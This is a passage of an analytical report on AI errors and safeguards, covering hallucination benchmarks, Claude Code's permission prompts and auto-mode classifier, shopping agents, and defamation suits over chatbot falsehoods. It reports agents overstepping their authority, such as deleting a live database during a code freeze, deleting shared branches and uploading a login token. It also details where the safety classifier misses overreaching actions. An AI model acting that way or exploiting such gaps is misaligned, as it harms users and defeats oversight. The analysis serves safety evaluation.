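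A chatbot can also avoid false citations by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, though it is useless for most purposes. Their lower limit on errors applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a developer can get below it by training the model to depart from the patterns of its training text.

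External checks work in a similar way. A model connected to CourtListener still can't answer every legal question correctly, but the system can withhold any citation it can't match to a case there. So a chatbot that rarely presents an invented case as real is still possible, even though the theorems rule out one that always answers correctly.

To abstain well, a model needs some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research in which larger models judged their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This ability can weaken in later training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning.

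### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions cover law, health, business and other fields, and each has a short, exact answer such as a name or a date. Models have no access to search and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

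The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. The table shows results from the current version of the test. The results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rest come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

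| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise abstained or was partly right. This hallucination rate is a share of those failures, not of all the model's answers, so a model that answers nearly every question correctly could have a high rate and still make few errors.

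Differences this large among leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model. But the exact figures also depend on the questions. On the previous version of the test, Argon's rate was 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed between versions, from 51% to 50%.

Companies also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which was changed to 2% later the same day. These rates can be compared with Artificial Analysis's 51% only if both tests count the same thing. For example, a rate calculated over all answers would be much lower than one calculated only over the questions that a model failed.

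AA-Omniscience leaves out much of what matters for legal research. It doesn't test whether a model quotes a decision accurately or understands the decision. Because the models can't search, it doesn't show how often a chatbot with a legal database would guess. The questions are deliberately hard, and ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot to abstain when unsure. The test also treats every wrong answer as equally serious.

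### The price of abstention

A model could achieve a hallucination rate of zero by refusing to answer anything. Artificial Analysis therefore also calculates a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But a model that never answered would still have ranked fourth, with a score of 0, among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

The published rates and scores make it possible to work out roughly what each of three models would do with 100 questions.

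| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Someone who switched from Opus to Argon would avoid about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions but lose about 17 right ones. That would be worthwhile if a wrong answer did slightly more harm than a right answer did good. Choosing Argon over Carbon is harder to justify, because it avoids only two or three wrong answers and loses ten right ones. A wrong answer would have to do about four times as much harm as a right answer did good. A wrong citation in a court filing could easily do that much harm, unlike a wrong answer to a quiz question.

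These models differ in knowledge as well as caution, so the comparison doesn't show how many right answers are lost to abstention alone. To measure that, a researcher would have to test one model at several confidence thresholds and count the right and wrong answers at each.

Some tests now reward caution. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of a model's score in the company's main ranking, and a low hallucination rate counts for another 5%. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% and changed in no other way would therefore gain 2.75 points out of 100. That could matter to a developer, since only one point separated Carbon from Opus in November.

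Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also describes a stricter test, Harvey LAB-AA, in which AI agents complete 120 legal tasks. An agent receives no credit if its work contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a court would treat a brief, but the test can't measure what users lose when an agent is too cautious to be useful.

How much an abstention hurts users depends on what they can do next. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can look up the missing case in minutes, while someone without a lawyer or a legal database may have nowhere else to look. The system can reduce this harm by searching when it would otherwise answer "I don't know." Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that can detect gaps in their knowledge may be especially suitable for this, even if they have learned fewer facts, because they can pass a question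 to an outside source instead of guessing.

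## Coding agents: permission prompts and automatic blocking

A coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, can do harm before anyone reads its output, whereas a false citation does harm only if someone relies on it. A notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't help once the agent has deleted a database, so the warning has to come before the action, as a permission prompt.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, counts 11 warnings in capital letters that failed to enforce the freeze. The warnings were addressed to the model, and the tests of medical chatbots showed that models don't always follow instructions. Replit could have enforced the freeze by cutting off the agent's access to the database.

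*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several similar accidents from a log that Anthropic keeps of incidents among its own staff. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In both cases, the agent went further than the user had authorized while pursuing the user's goal, and no attacker was involved.

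### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. When it asks for permission, the process has four steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a command that deletes four branches.
2. The software around the model holds the command and shows it to the user.
3. The user approves it, refuses it, or tells the software to stop asking about commands of that kind.
4. The software either runs the command or reports the refusal to the model, which can try something else.

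By default, Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

A prompt is hard to miss, because work stops until the user responds. But the user still has to read a line of code, work out what it would do, and decide whether that is what they wanted, and they may have to do this dozens of times a day.

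Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users could have an approval rate this high. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The number of people who switch the prompts off is better evidence that users find them tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Such a rule is sensible for one harmless command, but many users had approved any program written in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

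### Blocking instead of asking

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode the software treats actions in three ways:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them later with version control software, which records every change.
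- Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to a classifier.

The classifier is a language model. It first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve an action the user never authorized.

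When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode therefore constrains outputs first and falls back on permission prompts. The classifier is supposed to block a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. A user who still wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

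In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic supported the change with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The classifier then judged the same commands.

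Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The published counts show how far their decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together, they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

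Testers also refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Warning fatigue could explain the drop, and it fits what happened with browser warnings and phone apps. Testers who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, though, so those who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. In either case, fatigue can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

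The sample is large, and the 95% confidence interval for the testers' rate is roughly 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance matters little. The setting is a bigger worry, because Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, and the testers had nothing to lose since they were not working on their own code. Laboratory studies of browser warnings suggest that developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier.

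The choice of commands also favored the classifier, because software can recognize a "clearly dangerous" command without knowing what the user intended. The experiment measured only misses, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement of the same name, Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't produce safe behavior, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Deliberate attacks on agents can also succeed, whether a person or a classifier does the checking.

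### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

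This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when changing production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because they contain more of the dangerous work.

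The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. It could find out which mode is safer by randomly assigning new users a default mode for a month and counting accidents across all their sessions.

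At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were correct.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's engineers had earlier measured both kinds of error on actions from real work. They ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic and on 52 actions in which the agent had overreached.

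| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through. The estimated miss rate is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent might overwrite the shared history of that change. The classifier would treat the request as permission for the overwrite, although the user had never mentioned one.

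*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested this weakness independently with deliberately ambiguous requests. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 versions of four tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling a job, restarting a service and deleting old files. The versions differed in how precisely the user named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the overreaching actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones, according to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the misses were file edits, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier.

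The 81% miss rate comes from deliberately vague requests and the 17% rate from actions in ordinary work, so the two are consistent. The higher rate shows that users have an advantage when a request is vague, because only they know which branches they meant by "old branches". The 1,053 testers could not use that kind of knowledge, because the code wasn't theirs and the planted command was unrelated to what they wanted.

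### Applying the break-even rule

The rule from the beginning of the report favors a constraint when *p*(*c* − *w*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*fV*. For Claude Code, *w* is the 13.6% of dangerous commands that people caught, *c* is the 89% that the classifier caught, and *f* is the 0.4% of harmless actions that it blocked. Nobody has published the share of actions that are dangerous, so suppose it is one in 1,000. Then:

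- the extra harm prevented is 0.001 × (0.89 − 0.136) × *L* = 0.000754*L*;
- the value lost is 0.999 × 0.004 × *V* = 0.003996*V*.

Blocking does better when a dangerous action does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. That threshold is low, because a wrongly blocked agent usually tries another way, which might waste a minute. Blocking would then be worthwhile if the average dangerous action took more than about five minutes to repair, and restoring a deleted database can take days.

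However, the three rates come from different tests. The first two are for clearly dangerous commands in a study with paid testers, while the third is for ordinary work by Anthropic's staff with an earlier version of the classifier. Changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Blocking wins if a dangerous action costs more than |
|---|---|
| As above | 5.3 times a wrongly blocked one |
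| The classifier misses 17% | 5.8 times |
| The user catches 80% | 44 times |
| One action in 10,000 is dangerous | 53 times |
| Error rates from the test with ambiguous requests | about 3,700 times |

The last row still assumes that people catch 13.6%. If users caught more than 19% of the overreaching actions in that test, the prompt would do better however large the loss. It seems likely that they would, since the question is what they themselves meant.

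Prompts also interrupt users. If a wrongly blocked action wastes a minute, false alarms add an average of about a quarter of a second per action. Answering a prompt takes longer than that, so the time saved could justify blocking instead of prompting even if no action were dangerous. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt a new feature early may differ from other teams.

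The same arithmetic can be used to set how strict the classifier should be. Skipping the second look would catch more overreaching actions (93.4% instead of 83%) but would block 8.5% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, skipping it is worthwhile only when a dangerous action does about 780 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. If a wrong block wastes one minute, that threshold is 13 hours of lost work. Edits to a test program would rarely do that much harm, but damage to a live database easily could. A company could therefore use the stricter setting for production systems and the looser one everywhere else.

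Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions by hand when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though people caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions in an experiment. The advice makes sense for an expert who knows the system and checks a few commands slowly, and Anthropic's engineers concede that such a person may lose protection by switching to auto mode. But manual approval replaces the classifier, so the expert has to catch more than 83% to 89% of dangerous actions to do better than it. Vorwerck describes engineers at Nuro, a customer that develops self-driving technology, who forbid the most dangerous commands outright and use the classifier to screen the rest.

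Willison instead concludes that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This reduces *L* in the rule instead of trying to improve *c*. It would also have protected the database in the Replit accident, but the agent couldn't have done any legitimate work on it.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so the same people who approve nearly every command evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

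Plans differ from command prompts in several ways that could explain this. They appear less often, and they describe the work in ordinary language, so users don't have to decode a command. Users can also judge better than any classifier whether a plan matches what they want. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried out any of it yet.

The 39% doesn't measure how often people notice danger in plans, though. Someone may reject a plan because it uses the wrong color for a button, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. To measure detection, Anthropic could repeat its experiment with a harmful step hidden in a plan.

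If rare prompts do get more attention, a classifier can help by limiting prompts to the actions it flags. In 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, it would flag 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Users would see a prompt about once in 200 actions, and 18% of prompts would concern a real danger, compared with 0.1% if every action triggered one. Users would have a reason to take such targeted warnings seriously. The prompts would also need to explain what the action would do. Most developers could decide whether to approve an action described as "This will delete 14 branches that your colleagues use", but if they saw only the command, they would have to find out for themselves that colleagues use the branches.

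An engineer at Nuro had built a similar program before auto mode existed. It sent each action to a small model, which approved about 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person.

Agents can also ask less often by predicting the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should be allowed to share in various situations. A model trained on their choices predicted other choices with 85.1% accuracy. But participants often granted too much access or too little, and a system that imitates them will copy those mistakes. High accuracy can also be misleading when people approve nearly every request. A program that approved every command in Claude Code would match users' decisions 97% of the time but would not block any harmful commands.

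### Agents that shop and send email

Consumer agents now act for people who, unlike developers, can't read code. OpenAI's Dots are among the most capable of these agents. A Dot has its own computer, works through the apps its user connects, and keeps working between conversations. The user decides what it may do alone and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

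Users must approve every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system that OpenAI launched for Dots in November 2026, initially for Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The agent never receives the real card number. Refunds can also require approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that the price of a television has dropped by $300 and starts a refund request once the user approves.

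OpenAI's earlier agents had firmer limits. Its Operator agent asked for confirmation before finalizing a transaction, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks, according to an OpenAI safety document. The later ChatGPT agent was trained to refuse banking tasks at launch, Sherwood News reported. Amazon also stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

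| Action | Rule | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buying through ChatGPT Wallet | The user approves each purchase | The user may be able to return the item or dispute the charge |
| Requesting a refund with a Dot | The user approves the request first | The user can usually withdraw it |
| Working on an email site with Operator | The user has to watch | Nobody can take back a message that someone has read |
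| Banking with ChatGPT agent at launch | The model refuses | A transfer may be hard to recover |

A purchase prompt should work better than a prompt about a shell command, because most people buy things a few times a day at most and anyone can understand a list of items and a price. The fingerprint check adds less than it seems to, because it proves who approved the purchase but not that they read the order. Extra clicks also did little to deter people who had already decided to ignore a browser warning.

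Being able to undo an action lowers *L*, which can justify a weaker safeguard. But OpenAI promises existing card protections only for "eligible disputes" (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). These may cover a defective item but not a wrong item that the user approved without reading the order. In that case, the Wallet's record of each approval could be used as evidence against the user, though it would help a user whose agent bought something they hadn't approved.

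Email is harder because a message can cause harm as soon as someone reads it. The manager who oversees Claude Code at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, is enthusiastic about auto mode, but he set it not to approve emails or Slack messages automatically because he doesn't like the agent communicating with other people for him. Companies could also make email partly reversible by holding each message for ten minutes before sending it.

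OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Users would then set a constraint once instead of answering many small prompts. A limit of $200 a month caps a user's losses at that amount even if they never look at another order, but only if the payment system enforces the limit, so that a mistaken agent can't exceed it.

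## Defamation: when the person harmed never saw the warning

Unlike people who let an agent do their shopping, someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used the chatbot or seen its warnings. A warning can protect this person only through its effect on whoever reads the accusation, a stranger with little reason to check it. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements made to others that damage their reputation, and courts have begun to decide how much a warning matters in these suits.

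### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. After several failed attempts, he received a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2024), an accusation that ChatGPT had invented.

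Riehl was unusually hard to fool. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots hallucinate and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. He also knew that this version of ChatGPT had a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he already knew about the suit, and after an hour and a half of further research he was sure that the summary was false.

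Riehl therefore completed every step from noticing a warning to acting differently. But the disclaimers may have had little effect, because his own knowledge gave him much better reasons to doubt the output.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds:

1. **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as stating facts about Walters without trying to verify it. The warnings mattered most here. Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about errors, as MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports. She also relied on his experience with ChatGPT and on the cutoff date.
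2. **No fault.** Walters could show neither negligence nor "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.
3. **No damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He had also never made the request for a retraction that he needed to claim punitive damages.

The negligence reasoning Goldman quotes does not depend on the warnings. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would do to prevent errors, or that OpenAI had done less. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. The warnings did count against a finding of actual malice, as did OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations. OpenAI's expert described those efforts as industry-leading, and Walters did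 not rebut him.

Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. He argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not defeat a libel claim, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison is good, but it did not fit his case, because the only person who saw the chatbot's statements about him had not believed them.

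### Readers who have no reason to check

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says its sales staff noticed late in 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. Former customers allegedly said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The ruling did not address whether the statements were defamatory.

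Making customers like these doubt what they read may not be enough. Suppose a homeowner is choosing between two equally good installers and reads that the state has sued one of them. A warning persuades the homeowner that the report is 90% likely to be false. The homeowner can still avoid the remaining 10% risk by hiring the other installer, who is just as good, so the accused company loses the job anyway. Doubt could lead the man with asthma to the safe choice, but here the cautious choice harms the company. The company is safe only if the homeowner checks the report and learns that it is false, and the homeowner gains little from checking.

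A warning that only partly works also leaves a lot of harm when an accusation reaches many people. In the experiments on false headlines, fact-checkers' labels reduced belief by 28%. If 10,000 people would otherwise have believed an accusation, a warning that worked as well would leave 7,200 believers, and a generic notice would probably leave more.

Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media law site Inforrm, expects the reasoning in *Walters* to become harder to apply as people come to trust AI and stop checking it. She notes that a similar claim might fail in England on different grounds, because English law requires serious harm to reputation, and a statement does very little harm if its only reader doesn't believe it. That requirement depends on the harm to the victim, so it would not protect a company whose chatbot had misled thousands of people.

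### The suits against Google

American courts have not yet decided whether disclaimers protect a company in such cases. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused in July to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including several that he had committed sexual assault or been accused of it. Google does not claim that any of them are true.

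Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the statements, and that they also counted against actual malice. Adams declined to consider the warnings yet because she had no evidence of their wording, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She added that *Walters* was decided only after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the accusation.

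The ruling is a weak sign of who will win, because at this stage Starbuck only had to show that success was possible. He claims that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he treats the AI's output as false everywhere else in his complaint. The objection is reasonable, but Adams also left it for later.

Starbuck also alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The contents of those letters could matter a great deal, because a company that has received an accurate complaint knows which answer is wrong, and readers can't learn that from a generic notice.

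James Keene, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he alleges the overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google argued that the overviews are starting points for research and carry a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". In September 2026 a federal judge let part of the case proceed and treated whether a disclaimer even appeared as a disputed fact. Keene filed an amended complaint in October.

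Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and he then advised Meta on bias in AI. The settlement left the legal effect of Meta's warnings undecided.

### Decisions that gave notices less weight

German courts have been less receptive to the argument that readers should know a chatbot may be wrong. In August 2025 the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok posted that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any government money, and xAI submitted no evidence that the claim was true. In September the Hamburg regional court issued a preliminary injunction against repeating the claim, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025).

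The order does not discuss a disclaimer, but the court rejected the related argument that an accusation is harmless if users know an AI wrote it. The court saw no reason to think that users discount a statement merely because of its source. Grok presented its posts as based on facts, so users would give them extra weight.

A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), went further in May 2026. A Google overview had linked two affiliated publishing companies to subscription traps and to unrelated businesses. Google argued that users could follow the links beside the text and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it by further research. It compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper.

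The court also noted that the overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable, so a company that displays a clear warning might still avoid liability. But the court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to treat every overview as untrustworthy and check all the links. This makes it awkward for a company to rely on readers' distrust while promoting the feature as convenient. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

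Unlike the American suits, these injunctions do not require a German court to find a company at fault before ordering it to stop spreading a falsehood. Evidence that the company was careful and warned its users helped OpenAI on the question of actual malice, but such evidence matters much less when a court is deciding only whether the statement must stop.

People can also complain under data protection law. In 2024 the privacy organization noyb complained to the Austrian regulator about a wrong date of birth in ChatGPT's answers. In 2025 it complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons in a story that included his real home town. European Union law requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb argues that a disclaimer can't satisfy this duty because the data stay wrong whatever the reader believes.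 This is noyb's argument, not a ruling. The duty protects only people, so it would not help a business such as Wolf River.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia was similarly reluctant to make people check, although there the person harmed was the user. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The answer linked to a page on the same website with the correct rule, which did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

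### Blocking a name

A company that wants to prevent a false accusation against someone can stop its chatbot from answering any questions about that person. The software only has to recognize a name, which is much easier than judging whether a claim is true.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped to expose. Blocking his name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but it also kept users from learning what he had really done. Another blocked name was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Until the company fixed the error, ChatGPT could not name anyone called David Mayer.

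The break-even rule shows how large the loss from blocking a name can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of answers about people with a certain name contain a false accusation, and that warned users catch 15% of those. Blocking the name would prevent all the accusations but lose every good answer, so it does better than a warning only if an accusation does more than about 116 times as much harm as a good answer does good. A false accusation of murder may well do that much harm, but a wrong date of birth would not. Yet OpenAI told the complainant in noyb's Austrian case that it could not block the date without blocking other information about him.

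Blocking can also hide true reports that the public needs. A politician who has been convicted of a crime has a strong motive to demand a block, and a company that fears lawsuits has little reason to resist. Chatbots may also omit businesses that never asked to be blocked. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (2026), the web consultant Slobodan Manic predicts that cautious search tools will stop naming businesses that they could confuse with others. Such a business would avoid false accusations but lose customers who might have found it.

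### Correcting a claim

Correcting the false claim would leave everything else intact, but a language model has no single record about each person that an engineer can edit. A company can instead filter particular claims out of the answers, or give the model a reliable page to work from.

Keene's complaint suggests that a narrow correction could easily fail. He alleges that after he complained, Google privately apologized for an unknown error. More than a year later, in June 2026, an overview again described him as serving a life sentence. Others allegedly described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. A filter for the word "murder" would have missed all three, but one broad enough to stop every mention of crime would block the true story behind *Black Bird*, in which Keene goes to prison and befriends a suspected killer to obtain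 a confession.

Corrections also come late. The Munich publishers complained by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

### Requiring a source for accusations

A third constraint is to let a chatbot accuse a named person or business only if it has a source that supports the accusation. The system would need to:

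1. detect that a draft answer contains an accusation against someone;
2. open the page that the answer cites;
3. confirm that the page is about the same person or business;
4. confirm that the page supports the claim, including whether it reports an accusation or a conviction;
5. remove the accusation if any of these checks fails.

This might have prevented several of the statements in these lawsuits. In the Munich case, the first source for the overview was an article that did not mention the publishers, so the third step would have caught the mismatch. The court concluded that Google could compare its overviews with the pages behind them. Keene alleges that Google attributed his supposed life sentence to a Wikipedia article that did not mention one. Starbuck alleges that the sources for the accusations against him did not exist. ChatGPT could not have found a source for embezzlement by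 Walters, because there was none.

The later steps are harder because two people with the same name may live in the same city, and a page may itself be false. Software that checks legal citations has similar trouble deciding whether a real case supports a claim. Requiring a source would also suppress some true accusations, such as those in old newspapers that nobody has put online.

Nobody has measured the error rates of such a check on accusations. Suppose it caught 80% of false accusations and blocked 2% of good answers, with everything else in the example unchanged. It would then do better than a warning if a false accusation did more than about three times as much harm as a good answer did good. The table shows how the three constraints would affect three invented people called Anna Berger.

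| Constraint | A false claim that Berger the dentist committed fraud | A true report that Berger the mayor took bribes | A question about Berger the novelist's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the name | Stopped | Suppressed | Unanswered |
| Correct the claim after a complaint | Stopped late, and may return in other words | Kept, unless the filter is too broad | Answered |
| Require a source | Stopped, unless the system confuses the dentist with the mayor | Kept if the system can find a report | Answered |

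A chatbot can withhold less true information if it reports accusations as accusations. Google showed the Munich court real customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court held that the reviews did not prove the overview's claims. The overview could still have told shoppers that some reviewers reported these problems, without presenting fraud as fact.

### Less harm or less liability

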